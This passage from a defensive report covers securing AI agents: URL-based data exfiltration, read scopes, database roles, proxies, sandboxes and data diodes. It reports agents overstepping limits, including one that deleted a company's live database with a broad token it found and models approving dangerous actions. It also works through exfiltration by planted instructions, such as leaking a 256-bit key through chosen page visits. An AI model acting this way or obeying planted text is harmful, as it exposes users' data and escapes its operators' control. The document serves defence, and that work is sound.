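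After the fix, ChatGPT would open only the exact addresses it had received. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that a researcher got around this by supplying a set of ready-made addresses. The agent leaked data one character at a time by choosing which address to open. Anthropic's Claude had a similar flaw until July 2026. Its page-fetching tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched, so a researcher built a site whose links spelled out names letter by letter. He learned the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following such links.

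*Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter test that OpenAI now uses. A separate program explores the public web and records the addresses it finds, without access to any user's conversations. ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if it is in that record. An address newly composed from a user's private data is very unlikely to be there. If an address is not in the record, ChatGPT looks for a different site or warns the user before opening it. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites, partly because many trusted sites forward visitors to other sites, which an attacker might control.

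This test still lets an agent leak information by choosing which public addresses to visit. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that a fairly large blog probably already has 36 recorded pages, enough for one per letter and digit, and that an attacker could use thousands. Users can also click through the warning, and a page that passes the test is not necessarily trustworthy.

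Lockdown Mode, an optional setting OpenAI announced in February 2026, closes more routes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off Deep Research, the agent mode and file downloads. Willison approves because these limits do not depend on an AI model's judgement. He also infers that ChatGPT's normal settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

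OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists what the setting leaves open. Planted instructions can still arrive in a stored page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. The setting does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In company-managed workspaces, connected apps may stay available, and administrators have to decide which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them against enabling any action that changes something unless they can confirm that an attacker would not see the result.

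### Counting the leak in bits

If an attacker can tell which of N permitted addresses an agent requested, each request can still leak up to log₂ N bits. With 1,024 permitted addresses, that is up to 10 bits per request.

Suppose the attacker runs a large public website and numbers 1,024 of its pages from 0 to 1,023. The agent has read a 256-bit key, which is a string of 256 ones and zeros. Planted text instructs the agent to divide the key into 25 groups of ten bits and one group of six, treat each group as a number, and open the page with that number. The agent can then convey the whole key in 26 requests. Each address is public and harmless, so a filter that looks for private data in addresses will not detect the leak.

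Cutting the list of permitted addresses from 1,024 to 32 only doubles the number of requests needed to leak the key, from 26 to 52, because each request still conveys 5 bits. Who can see the requests matters much more than the length of the list, since N counts only the choices that the attacker can tell apart. If the company runs the three status pages that its log agent may open, an outsider who cannot see the company's network traffic learns nothing from which page the agent opens.

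A list of permitted sites can fail if it includes a site where strangers have accounts. Antigravity's default list included a site where anyone can set up a page and log the requests it receives. Another agent, Claude Cowork, was allowed to contact Anthropic's own servers, and researchers had it upload a user's files there under an attacker's account. A well-chosen list is still one of the better defences. Rahman and Kim (2026) compared several defences in *The Framing Gap*, using GPT-4o, an older model. No attack succeeded when they limited where the agent could send data, or when they kept the secret away from the part of the system that read strangers' text. A filter that inspected outgoing text failed every time against a simple code that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet.

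Caching, which means keeping stored copies of pages, hides every page choice the agent makes from the site's owner only if the provider stores all the copies in advance. If the provider waits to fetch a page until the agent first asks for it, that first request still leaks information to the owner.

Caching of this second type only stops repeated requests from reaching the site. Embrace The Red also suggests forbidding an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. With 36 addresses, either measure limits the leak to about 140 bits per session, well short of a 256-bit key. With 1,024 addresses, the measures are almost useless, because an agent can still leak about 259.5 bits by visiting 26 different pages in a chosen order (log₂(1,024 × 1,023 × … × 999)).

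Request limits work better if they apply across sessions. An agent that may make five requests per session, each to any of 1,024 addresses, can leak about 50 bits per session, so an attacker who can influence it repeatedly would need six sessions to get the 256-bit key. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a monitor that gives each destination an allowance of bits, which refills at a set rate. At 20 bits a day, stealing the key would take 13 days. If the company replaced its keys every week, the attacker would get at most 140 bits of any one key and would have to guess the other 116, which is not feasible.

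No practical limit protects short secrets, however. A four-digit PIN contains about 13.3 bits, so two requests can reveal it. Whether a patient is pregnant is a single bit. If an agent reads strangers' text and can make even one request that a stranger can see, the only dependable way to protect such facts is to keep the agent from reading them.

### Setting the read scope

The read scope is the set of information an agent may read for a given task. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the person responsible for the work set it with a privacy reviewer or a subject expert, rather than leave the choice to the agent. These two people first write down what the agent has to deliver. Then they leave out any information the agent doesn't need to do the task correctly, even if it would provide useful background or confirmation.

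Suppose the company wants to know why its checkout page was slow on Tuesday between 14:00 and 16:00. The agent has to look at all 400 servers but does not need to see everything on each one.

| Limit | Question | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What must the agent deliver, and when does its access end? | A report on the likely cause; access ends when the engineer accepts it |
| Record | Which records could change the answer? | Timings from all 400 servers, then detailed logs from the six slowest |
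| Field | Which parts of those records does the agent need? | Four timing fields from every server and ten log fields from the six; no customer names, browser names or passwords |
| Time window | Which period could contain the cause? | Tuesday, 14:00 to 16:00 |

If the company keeps 30 days of logs with 20 fields each, full access would cover 400 servers × 720 hours × 20 fields = 5,760,000 field-hours, where one field-hour is an hour of data from one field on one server. The restricted scope covers 400 × 2 × 4 = 3,200 field-hours of timings and 6 × 2 × 10 = 120 of detailed logs. Together, these make up about 0.06 percent of the total, and most of the data in them is numbers, which are hard to hide instructions in. Error messages are riskier because they may repeat a visitor's input, so the company could give the agent error codes instead.

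If the engineers disagree about whether the agent also needs timings from the previous Tuesday, they can settle it by running the task on an old incident whose cause they know, with and without the extra data. They should also check what somebody could work out about a customer or colleague by combining the chosen fields.

Sometimes more than one scope is sufficient and none is clearly the smallest. The agent might find the fault from either the web servers' logs or the database's list of slow queries. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that 30 to 33 percent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to email, files and calendars, had several minimal sets of permissions, compared with 3 percent for Google's equivalents. Official risk ratings may not settle the choice, since Microsoft's scale gave the same level to one permission that reached 11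 functions and another that reached 355. The person who approves the scope should therefore see the alternatives. The web servers' logs, for example, may be the better choice if the slow queries contain customers' search terms.

Software outside the model then has to enforce the scope. Many databases can provide a restricted view, which shows a program only certain rows and columns. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) also describes purpose-based access control, which compares the purpose of each request with the purpose for which the organisation collected the data. A hospital could use this to let its warning software read blood tests to estimate a patient's risk, but not to compile a list for a drug company.

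The agent will sometimes need information that nobody anticipated, so it should be able to ask for more. A person should decide whether to approve each request, because planted text may have prompted it. For the same reason, the agent should fill in a short form with the record, field and time window it wants, instead of arguing for access in free text.

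## Blocking writes outside the model

Recent experiments show that telling a model not to change things does not enforce a limit on the agent, although it is the simplest approach and takes almost no effort.

### What instructions achieve

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to get explicit approval before any dangerous action. The models then judged 150 proposed actions five times each, choosing whether to carry out the action, ask for confirmation or refuse. Some actions were ordinary work, and some were plainly dangerous, such as deleting a protected file. Others disguised a dangerous command, for example by writing a file's location in an unusual way. Together the models permitted 78 percent of the plainly dangerous actions and 95 percent of the disguised ones, and GPT-6 Astra permitted every action of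 both kinds.

Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission because it assumes that nobody is there to answer and the agent approves its own request. The figures therefore overstate the danger for an agent with an attentive supervisor. GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in about a third of all its judgments. But even if all those requests concerned dangerous actions, it would still have approved about 45 percent of the dangerous actions without asking. The models were also inconsistent. All five judgments of an action agreed in only 49 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model.

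Agents also tend to use wider permissions than a task needs, even when nobody is attacking them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated tasks, such as enrolling a student in a course. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three had narrow permissions and three had wide ones, such as an administrator's tool that skips the enrolment checks. Each narrow tool returned a temporary error the first time the agent called it and worked the second time. The researchers measured how often an agent used a wide tool within five turns while it still had a narrow one it hadn't tried.

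Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30 percent of tasks. The rate was 65 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10 percent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors raised the rate. GPT-5.2 chose a wide tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The models broke no rules, since their instructions let them try other tools after a failure, and an engineer in a hurry might do the same. But real systems fail often, so a designer who leaves a powerful tool available should expect the agent to use it eventually.

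Instructing agents to prefer narrow tools and to retry before switching helped, but less so once errors had accumulated. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It cut one Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 42 to 7 percent, but that model's use of wide tools rose from 50 to 61 percent. Training models specifically to avoid wide tools worked better. After about 2,000 worked examples and further practice with rewards, Qwen3-8B's use of wide tools fell from 65 to 27 percent. Removing the wide tools would prevent the remaining cases.

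### Checkpoints and confused deputies

Security engineers call the ideal enforcement software a reference monitor, a checkpoint that every call a program makes must pass through and that the program cannot alter. It should also be small enough for people to examine thoroughly. Jing built a system like this, in which a gate applies fixed rules to each action and keeps its rules and records where the agent cannot write. It has 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules. One person could read it all in a day or two, but testing still found four faults that design reviews had missed.

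A checkpoint only works if the agent can't bypass it. In April 2026 Cursor, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in under ten seconds. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent had run into a mismatched credential in a test environment and used an access token with broad permissions. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which hosted the database, explains that the agent found the token on disk and sent the deletion to an older interface. Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both.

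A related danger is the confused deputy, a privileged program that somebody tricks into misusing its authority. In the standard example, a compiler has permission to write usage records in a system folder that also holds the company's billing file. A customer asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills, which the customer could not have done directly. Iyer and Babu (2026) argue in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* that agents are inherently confused deputies, because they act on text that an attacker may have written. The remedy is to withhold the authority from the agent while it handles untrusted text.

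### Identities and database roles

Separate accounts for reading and writing can block writes outside the model. In July 2026 Microsoft advised companies to give each agent its own account with a named owner, and to use different roles or tools for reads and writes. The log agent's account can open logs but has no right to restart a server, and a separate program with its own account saves the report. If planted text leads the agent to request a restart, the server rejects the request.

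This guarantee depends on every server checking who is making each call. Companies often route an agent's calls through a gateway whose own account has all the permissions its tools need. If a server checks only the gateway's account, the gateway becomes a confused deputy, meaning that it can use its permissions to do things the caller isn't allowed to do. Microsoft therefore advises each service to check the caller's role again instead of trusting the software that forwarded the call.

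Separate accounts usually fail gradually. In Microsoft's example, a team gives an agent a broad reading role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants more write access than it needs. Another common mistake is to widen permissions after an access error without asking whether the agent should have made the request, according to *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The guidance recommends a fixed ceiling that holds even if somebody edits the account's permissions. Excess rights produce no errors, so the company has to look for them by comparing the rights it granted with the ones the agent has used.

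Databases have accounts called roles. A role that may only SELECT from certain tables cannot delete their rows directly, however the agent words its query. In September 2026, faults in an Amazon tool showed why the database should enforce this limit. The tool let agents query PostgreSQL and tried to block writes by searching each query for forbidden commands. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), the list of commands was incomplete, so a carefully written query might change data. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reported that a query might also run operating system commands on the database's host. A new version fixed both faults, but AWS still calls a restricted role "the strongest control".

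AWS also advises forcing the role's transactions to be read-only. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, this mode blocks INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and all CREATE commands, among others, but "does not prevent all writes to disk". It blocks COPY FROM, which loads data into a table, but not COPY TO, the command behind the second Amazon fault. If an administrator makes the mode a role's default, a program using the role can still turn the default off, even with a SELECT. The role's permissions therefore matter more than the mode.

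Permissions can also fail to block writes. Some database functions run with their owner's rights, whoever calls them, and PostgreSQL lets every role call a new function unless someone revokes that right. If such a function deletes old orders, a role with no right to delete anything can use it as a confused deputy to delete them. Unless the database logs which functions each role calls, the first sign may be missing orders.

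A read-only replica closes some of these gaps. It is a second copy of the database that receives every change from the main one and accepts none from users. Nobody can turn off read-only mode on a PostgreSQL replica. A long query on the replica also doesn't stop an engineer from restructuring a table in the main database, although the replica may cancel the query to keep up. This protection assumes that the agent cannot reach the main database and does not have an administrator role, since an administrator can run operating system commands from a replica too.

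Replicas most often fail by falling behind. If the copy is ten minutes old, the agent's queries still succeed, but its report may describe a problem that is already over. The tool should return the replica's delay with every answer.

### Checking each call

A proxy receives the agent's calls and determines which ones to forward to the tools. It can take into account the user's request, which the database does not receive. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program with this division of roles, in which the model only proposes actions and the surrounding software authorises them.

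The simplest proxies control which tools the agent has at each step. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of an agent that works out a total cost and then emails it to someone. During the calculation the agent has only a calculator, so planted text cannot make it send an email. Iyer and Babu reveal a risky tool only when the task needs it and a trusted step, such as the user's confirmation of a recipient, has authorised it. This assumes that untrusted text can't create the authorisation, and the defence failed when they let planted text forge it. Hiding tools also doesn't prevent the agent from passing bad parameters to a tool once it is available.

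ToolFence, the system behind the example of the redirected $100 payment, checks the parameters as well. Before the agent reads anything, a separate model writes a permission for each call the task should need, using only the user's request and a trusted list of tools. Each permission specifies where each sensitive parameter must come from. A value may have to match the user's request exactly or appear in a particular field of a particular tool's result. Ordinary code, with no model, then checks every proposed call against the permissions, including the tool, the parameters, the stage of the task and the number of times the agent has already used the permission. If no permission fits, another isolated model can grant one.

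In the payment example, the code refuses the attacker's call because the account does not match the bill. The same check could help the log agent. If the engineer asks about Tuesday from 14:00 to 16:00, the proxy can limit queries to that period, so planted text cannot extend them to the whole month.

Li and colleagues measured how much the parameter check contributes. In tests on Llama 3.3-70B, attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time without a defence, 5 percent with ToolFence, and 24 percent with ToolFence but without its parameter check. In another experiment, they collected 285 unauthorised calls. Checking only the tool's name let 89 percent of them through, while all the checks together let through five calls. Those five came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's, which no check on where a value came from can catch.

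ToolFence is much less effective against attacks that unfold over many steps. With Qwen3-max, these still succeeded 29 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent without a defence. Attackers can spread false records through a task until the harmful call looks like a normal part of the work, and the reviewing model may then grant overly broad permission.

A proxy can also approve one thing and run another. Jing's first version approved a description of an action, so an agent could get approval and then swap the file before it ran. Tying each approval to the file's exact contents raised the share of such tampering attacks blocked from 61 to 90 percent. Another version let agents use an approval twice. The records looked normal, and Jing found the fault only by deliberately reusing an approval.

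### Sandboxes and short-lived credentials

An operating system's sandbox limits which files a program may change and which network addresses it may contact. It acts when the program attempts a change or connection, so it doesn't have to interpret the command behind the attempt. This makes it useful for blocking attacks that a proxy misses. Jing tested 117 disguised attacks, of which 98 percent succeeded without any protection. A gate that only inspected the text of commands reduced the success rate to 44 percent, and the full set of checks reduced it to 31 percent. Adding a sandbox reduced it to 8 percent. Many of the attacks that the sandbox stopped had used an alternative spelling of a folder's name or had run through Python instead of the usual commands.

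The 8 percent comes from a simulation of the sandbox, so Jing also ran some of the attacks against the real one. In 88 comparable pairs of runs, the sandbox stopped 45 attacks that succeeded without it. But one attack deleted a file on a different drive, where the sandbox blocked writing but not deletion. The command reported success, and nothing recorded a refusal. Because a sandbox can fail without any warning, the company needs to check that files outside the agent's area still exist.

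A read-only mount lets a program read the files on a disk or in a folder, but the operating system refuses every write to them. The system doesn't even record when somebody last read a file. The company could give the log agent its logs this way. This protection depends on the agent having neither the administrator rights needed to change the mount nor another route to the same files.

A read-only mount can also fail to block changes because some items that look like files are connections to running programs. On Linux, Docker, a program that runs other software in isolated containers, receives commands through one of these connections. If the mounted folder includes that connection and the agent has permission to use it, the agent can make Docker delete containers despite the read-only mount. Industrial plants can avoid relying on software controls like this by using a hardware link that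 carries data in only one direction.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a mistake or theft can cause harm. AWS recommends that an agent's credentials expire after 15 to 60 minutes. A thief who needs 13 days to leak a key bit by bit gets almost nothing if the key changes every hour. This protection fails if the thief can request a new credential or if old, permanent ones still work.

Expiry dates on credentials do little to prevent immediate misuse. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a long-lived token, but the deletion took less than ten seconds, so a 15-minute token with the same permissions would have allowed it too. The company also has to search for old credentials that never expire, including copies in files the agent can read, because they cause no visible trouble, whereas a credential that expires too early stops the task and somebody notices.

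### One query through every layer

Suppose the log agent is investigating the slow checkout page, and the company has not yet replaced *run_sql* with five fixed queries. A planted error message claims that old orders are distorting the timings. The agent responds by proposing this query:

*SELECT archive_orders('2026-12-01')*

It looks like a read, but it calls a function that copies all orders before that date to an archive and then deletes them. An engineer wrote the function, and it runs with the engineer's rights.

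| Layer | What it does with the query | What would let the query through |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credential | Accepts it, because the agent's credential is valid for another ten minutes | Nothing more is needed |
| Proxy | Refuses it, because the engineer asked only for timings | A proxy that checks only whether a query starts with SELECT |
| Database role | Refuses it, because the role may not call this function | PostgreSQL's default, which lets every role call it |
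| Read-only transaction | Refuses the deletion inside the function | An earlier query that turned the default off |
| Replica | Refuses the deletion whatever the settings | A connection that leads to the main database instead |
| Sandbox | Blocks any connection except the one to the replica | A rule that allows the company's whole internal network |

The credential does not help here, because the agent is misusing its own access. Any of the other layers would protect the orders if the company set it up properly, but more layers don't always mean more protection. If the company keeps PostgreSQL's defaults and uses a proxy that looks only for SELECT, both the proxy and the role let the query through. Another program that inspects the query's text might not help much, since it could easily miss the same trick.

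The layers also help the company detect failures. If the database reports that it blocked a deletion because the transaction was read-only, no orders were lost, but the proxy and the role both let through a query they should have stopped. The company should treat that message as an alarm.

### The cost in blocked work

The same layers sometimes block legitimate work. Jing's system refused 6 of 54 ordinary tasks, or 11 percent, though with so few tasks the true rate could be anywhere from 5 to 22 percent. With instructions alone, every model carried out at least 29 of 30 ordinary tasks. If an agent handles 40 tasks a day and the system blocks 11 percent of them, an engineer who spends ten minutes on each blocked task will spend about 45 minutes a day on them.

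Many of these refusals are avoidable. Jing's gate refused none of the 54 tasks, and the sandbox refused the six mainly because it blocked writing in a temporary folder where the gate allowed it. A company can prevent such conflicts by generating both sets of rules from one list. It should also investigate when refusals rise, since a fault can make a system appear stricter. One fault in Jing's system did this by making two kinds of request fail every time.

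The overhead also depends heavily on the design of the proxy. Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with CaMeL, a stricter system that tracks where every piece of data came from. Both stopped all the attacks in this test, which used Qwen3-max. The time per task comes from a smaller set of runs.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 6.3 seconds |
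| ToolFence | 64.3% | 10.3 seconds |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 81.7 seconds |

ToolFence keeps most of its usefulness because it can add a permission that the original plan left out. When Li and colleagues removed that ability in their tests on Llama 3.3-70B, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 44 to 36 percent. An agent with no defence completed 40 percent. Attacks on ToolFence succeeded about 5 percent of the time with or without the added permissions. A company that doesn't want a model to grant permissions can have a person approve them, but this is slower.

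An agent that only observes should have fewer tasks blocked than these figures suggest, because all six tasks that Jing's sandbox blocked involved changing something. The tasks it does lose will mostly be reads that also need to write a little along the way. A long analysis may store partial results in a temporary table, which a PostgreSQL replica does not allow. An engineer can often rewrite the query to avoid needing the table. If not, the company can copy the relevant data to a separate database that nobody else uses and let the agent write there.

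## One-way links for sensors and industrial plants

Software enforces most of the layers that protect the company's database, and a wrong setting can open any of them. A chemical plant may want a stronger barrier, because a wrong command to a pump or valve can injure someone. A data diode is a device that carries data out of a network and has no physical means of carrying anything back.

A typical data diode has a light source in its sending half and a light detector in its receiving half, joined by an optical fibre. The fibre could carry light either way, but the receiving half can't shine light into it, and the sending half couldn't detect any. Some diodes do the same inside a single electronic part, where current lights a tiny lamp and a detector turns the light back into current. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) covers building diodes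 from ordinary parts.

If the pump model runs outside the diode, neither the model nor an attacker who takes over its computer can send a command through the link, whatever permissions the model has.

### Sending data without a reply

Most programs can't use such a link without help. TCP, the standard that most software uses to send data reliably, begins with the sender requesting a connection and waiting for a reply. The receiver then acknowledges data as it arrives, and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. A diode blocks the first reply, so the sender gives up before sending any readings.

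Engineers solve this with a pair of proxies. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes this arrangement for the older control systems of electricity grids. The plant's database connects to a proxy on its own side, which acknowledges the data as TCP requires, repackages it and sends it across the diode without needing a reply. A second proxy, outside the plant, unpacks the data and passes it to the model's computer over a new, ordinary connection. Any reply from that computer stops at the second proxy.

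The acknowledgement the database receives therefore proves only that the first proxy has the data. If the second proxy crashes, the plant keeps sending readings and nobody there sees an error. The first proxy should number its packets and send a short signal every few seconds, even when there are no new readings. The computer outside can then detect a gap in either and mark the forecast as out of date.

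Suppose the link loses 1 packet in 1,000 at random and the plant sends 10,000 a day. If the proxy sends each packet once, about 10 a day never arrive. If it sends three copies, a packet is lost only when all three fail, a probability of 0.001³, or one in a billion. This triples the traffic. The proxy should also space the copies out, because they may all fail together if the receiver is briefly overloaded.

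An error-correcting code needs much less extra traffic. If the proxy sends the readings 4, 7 and 2, followed by their sum, 13, and the 7 is lost, the receiver can calculate it as 13 − 4 − 2. Sending one extra packet of this kind for every ten adds 10 percent to the traffic and lets the receiver repair any single loss in the group of eleven. The chance of two or more losses in a group is about 0.000055, so at 1,000 groups a day, the receiver would get a group it couldn't repair about once every 18 days.

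No error-correcting code can guarantee that all data arrives over a strictly one-way link. *Lightweight FEC* (2019) therefore proposes a diode that lets the receiver send back a tiny message about what is missing. This design would be a poor choice for the pump, because a few lost vibration readings barely affect a forecast, and the plant would have to trust whatever logic limits what the return path can carry.

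### What has to fail before a command gets through

A firewall filters network traffic according to rules. A common rule lets the plant's computers open connections to the outside but blocks connections opened from outside. Replies still come back over the permitted connections, so data flows both ways. A software gateway is a program that reads approved values from the plant and provides copies to outsiders, so the two networks never connect directly.

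| Barrier | What could let a command through |
|---|---|
| Firewall rule | A mistaken rule, a stolen administrator's password, a fault in the firewall's software, or a fault in the plant program that reads the replies |
| Software gateway | A setting that allows copying into the plant, or a fault that gives an attacker control of the gateway |
| Data diode | Another route into the plant, such as a bypass cable, a forgotten modem or an infected laptop |

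An attacker in another country could exploit several of the faults in the first two rows. To get past the diode, the attacker needs another way in, which the plant can look for by inspecting its cables and equipment. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* adds that firewalls need regular updates while diodes seldom do. The proxies on either side of the diode are ordinary software and still need regular updates, but a fault in the outer proxy can't make the link two-way.

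Buyers should check which part of a product a security certificate covers. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Certification Report* (2022) concerns a device that physically enforces one-way transmission. A certification document from the manufacturer OPSWAT (2024) covers a software component of its optical diode product and attributes the one-way flow to software and hardware together. Both products may be sound, but a buyer who wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on software needs evidence about the hardware.

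A diode can also face the other way. A military network may use one to bring data in without letting secrets out, which is also the purpose of the Bell-LaPadula writing rule. The plant's diode serves Biba's purpose, because it stops less trustworthy computers from altering more trustworthy ones, but it does not keep the plant's readings secret. The security manual of New Zealand's GCSB, an intelligence agency, notes that incoming and outgoing data need separate paths. A plant that adds a second diode for incoming data has a two-way link, and its effect inventory should record the commands that could arrive.

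### Current official guidance

Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The general US reference on protecting them is NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82, Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). Revision 3, the current edition, replaced the 2015 edition in September 2023. In July 2024 NIST noted some possible updates but did not make them official.

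CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave more specific advice on AI in December 2025 in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which it wrote with partners in the United States and six other countries. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out, so that the AI system needs no standing access to the plant's network. For data going to business networks, they recommend "one-way transfer patterns". They also advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't require a diode. A plant could push its data through a firewall, but would then rely on the firewall to control what came back.

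In March 2021 a committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called for hardware-based one-way links wherever systems of high safety significance communicate with less important ones. It wanted the NRC to check for these links when reviewing a reactor's design. *Concerns Pertaining to Uni-Directional Communications (Not Implemented in Software)* (Sampson, 2021) explains why a review team rejected a mandate. All operating US reactors had already committed to one-way hardware between their protected networks and external ones. The team concluded that a mandate would add no protection, would reduce flexibility and might force the NRC to grant exemptions to new reactors designed for remote operation.

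That argument is stronger for existing reactors than for new ones. Existing plants had already committed to using a diode, at least at their outer boundary, whereas for a new plant "flexibility" could mean leaving the diode out. The team was right that a remotely operated reactor has to receive commands, which an outward-facing diode would block. But that objection does not apply to a diode in front of an AI system that only observes, which has nothing to send back.

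The committee also complained that cybersecurity reviews came too late, and later evidence supports the complaint. *Cybersecurity Audits Alongside a Digital Instrumentation and Controls Licensing Review* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) explains that the NRC evaluated the cybersecurity of new digital systems after installation. A plant that waits until then to address security may have to redesign the system and apply for approval again.

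The NRC then drafted a revision of its guidance, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), which sorts a plant's computers into security levels. The draft allows data to flow only one way, from Level 4, which holds the safety systems, to Level 3, and from Level 3 to Level 2. It also provides for exceptions in which a computer at a lower level contacts one at a higher level, if the plant justifies them and analyses the risk. The final version appeared on February 3, 2023, according to Gavrilas's *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1* (2023).

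These guides describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations, but plants may choose others. The NRC's March 2026 guide for reactors under a newer licensing framework is more permissive and says data diodes "may be used" to limit a network's boundary. In June 2026 the NRC proposed extending that guide to plants licensed under the older rules. The proposal still cites the 2015 edition of NIST's guide, so a plant that follows the proposal should also check the 2023 edition.

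### A pump forecast behind a diode

Suppose vibration sensors on a pump feed the plant's database, which sends readings through a data diode to the model. The model can't stop the pump, open a valve or change an alarm limit. It also can't do some useful, harmless things, such as requesting a missing reading or more detail.

Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what to send. A sensor that takes 10,000 two-byte measurements a second produces about 1.7 gigabytes a day, while a summary of 20 four-byte numbers every ten seconds produces 0.7 megabytes. CISA favours sending just the features or summaries that the AI system needs, which also exposes less about the plant. But if the forecast worsens, the model can't retrieve the detailed measurements that might show which bearing is damaged. As a compromise, the plant could send one minute of full data every hour, which would add about 29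 megabytes a day.

The forecast also needs its own screen. The control room's existing screens usually belong to the plant's network, which the model can no longer reach. CISA suggests that tools for monitoring a predictive maintenance system should ideally appear in the operators' existing displays, but with the model outside the diode, that would require a path back into the plant. A separate screen connected only to the outer network is less convenient but keeps the link one-way. It also prevents an engineer from simply connecting the forecast to a program that stops the pump at 0.9, because that would first require a new route into the plant.

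Even with a diode in place, an operator can still stop a pump because of a false forecast. Suppose the plant has 40 pumps and the model makes one forecast per pump per week for 50 weeks, or 2,000 forecasts a year. Ten of them precede a real failure. If the model raises an alarm for nine of those ten and for 3 percent of the other 1,990, it produces about 60 false alarms, and 9 of the 69 alarms, or 13 percent, are genuine. Operators who stop the pump at every alarm would make about 60 needless stops a year. The actual number depends on how often operators follow the alarms.

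An attacker could produce a false forecast. Suppose someone takes over the outer proxy and changes a vibration reading from 2 millimetres per second to 9. The model works as designed and puts the chance of failure at 0.94. The operator then stops the pump, although the attacker sent nothing through the diode.

An NRC report on links to safety systems distinguishes a communication failure, in which a message is lost, from an information failure, in which a message looks valid but is wrong. Error-correcting codes address only the first kind, so they don't help here. A digital signature that the plant attaches to each reading would reveal the altered number. But an attacker who controls the model's own computer could leave the readings alone and change the forecast.

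It is better to check the forecast at the plant. The attacker can't reach the plant's network through the diode, so the gauge in the control room still shows 2. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses. When the forecast is the only reason to stop a pump, the plant could require someone to look at the pump and its gauges first. This takes a few minutes, an acceptable delay when the forecast is for the coming week.

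Sudden faults need an automatic cut-out that sits inside the plant and works without the model. The cut-out also protects against the opposite attack, in which someone feeds the model old, healthy readings so that the forecast stays low while a bearing fails.

### Sensors that disturb or accept commands

Comparing the forecast with the gauge doesn't help if both use the same faulty sensor. Some sensors also change what they measure. A vibration sensor adds mass to the part it sits on, which lowers the part's natural frequency because that frequency is proportional to 1/√mass. If a 20-gram sensor sits on a bracket that behaves like a 200-gram weight on a spring, the frequency falls by about 4.7 percent. On a 100-kilogram pump housing, the same sensor would lower the frequency by only about 0.01 percent. Some flow meters narrow the pipe, so the pump has to work harder.

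Frequent requests for readings may also slow an old controller. A diode doesn't prevent this, because the program making the requests is on the plant's side.

Many modern sensors also accept commands, sometimes over the same wires that carry the reading. A common type reports its measurement as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. Suppose 4 milliamps means no vibration and 20 means a vibration of 20 millimetres per second, so a vibration of 10 produces 12 milliamps. If someone sends a command that changes the sensor's range to 0–40, the same vibration produces only 8 milliamps. The control system still assumes the old range, so it shows 5. Every reading is now half the true value, and a cut-out that relies on this sensor may not act in time.

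A diode between the database and the model stops the model from sending such a command, but an engineer's laptop or an infected computer inside the plant could still send it. Some sensors have a physical switch that blocks configuration changes, which the plant should use. The plant can also pass on only a copy of the electrical signal, through a circuit that carries no digital messages. The NRC's 2022 draft gives analogue communication at strategic points as one way to isolate digital equipment.

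Even a sensor with no digital parts depends on the tools people use to calibrate it. In an example from the NRC's June 2026 proposal, an attacker compromises a digital calibration system through its supply chain, and that system then miscalibrates an analogue one. The effect inventory should therefore cover calibration tools as well as sensors. To check a reading that matters, the plant should use a different kind of sensor and calibrate it with different equipment.

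### Repairs, updates and clocks

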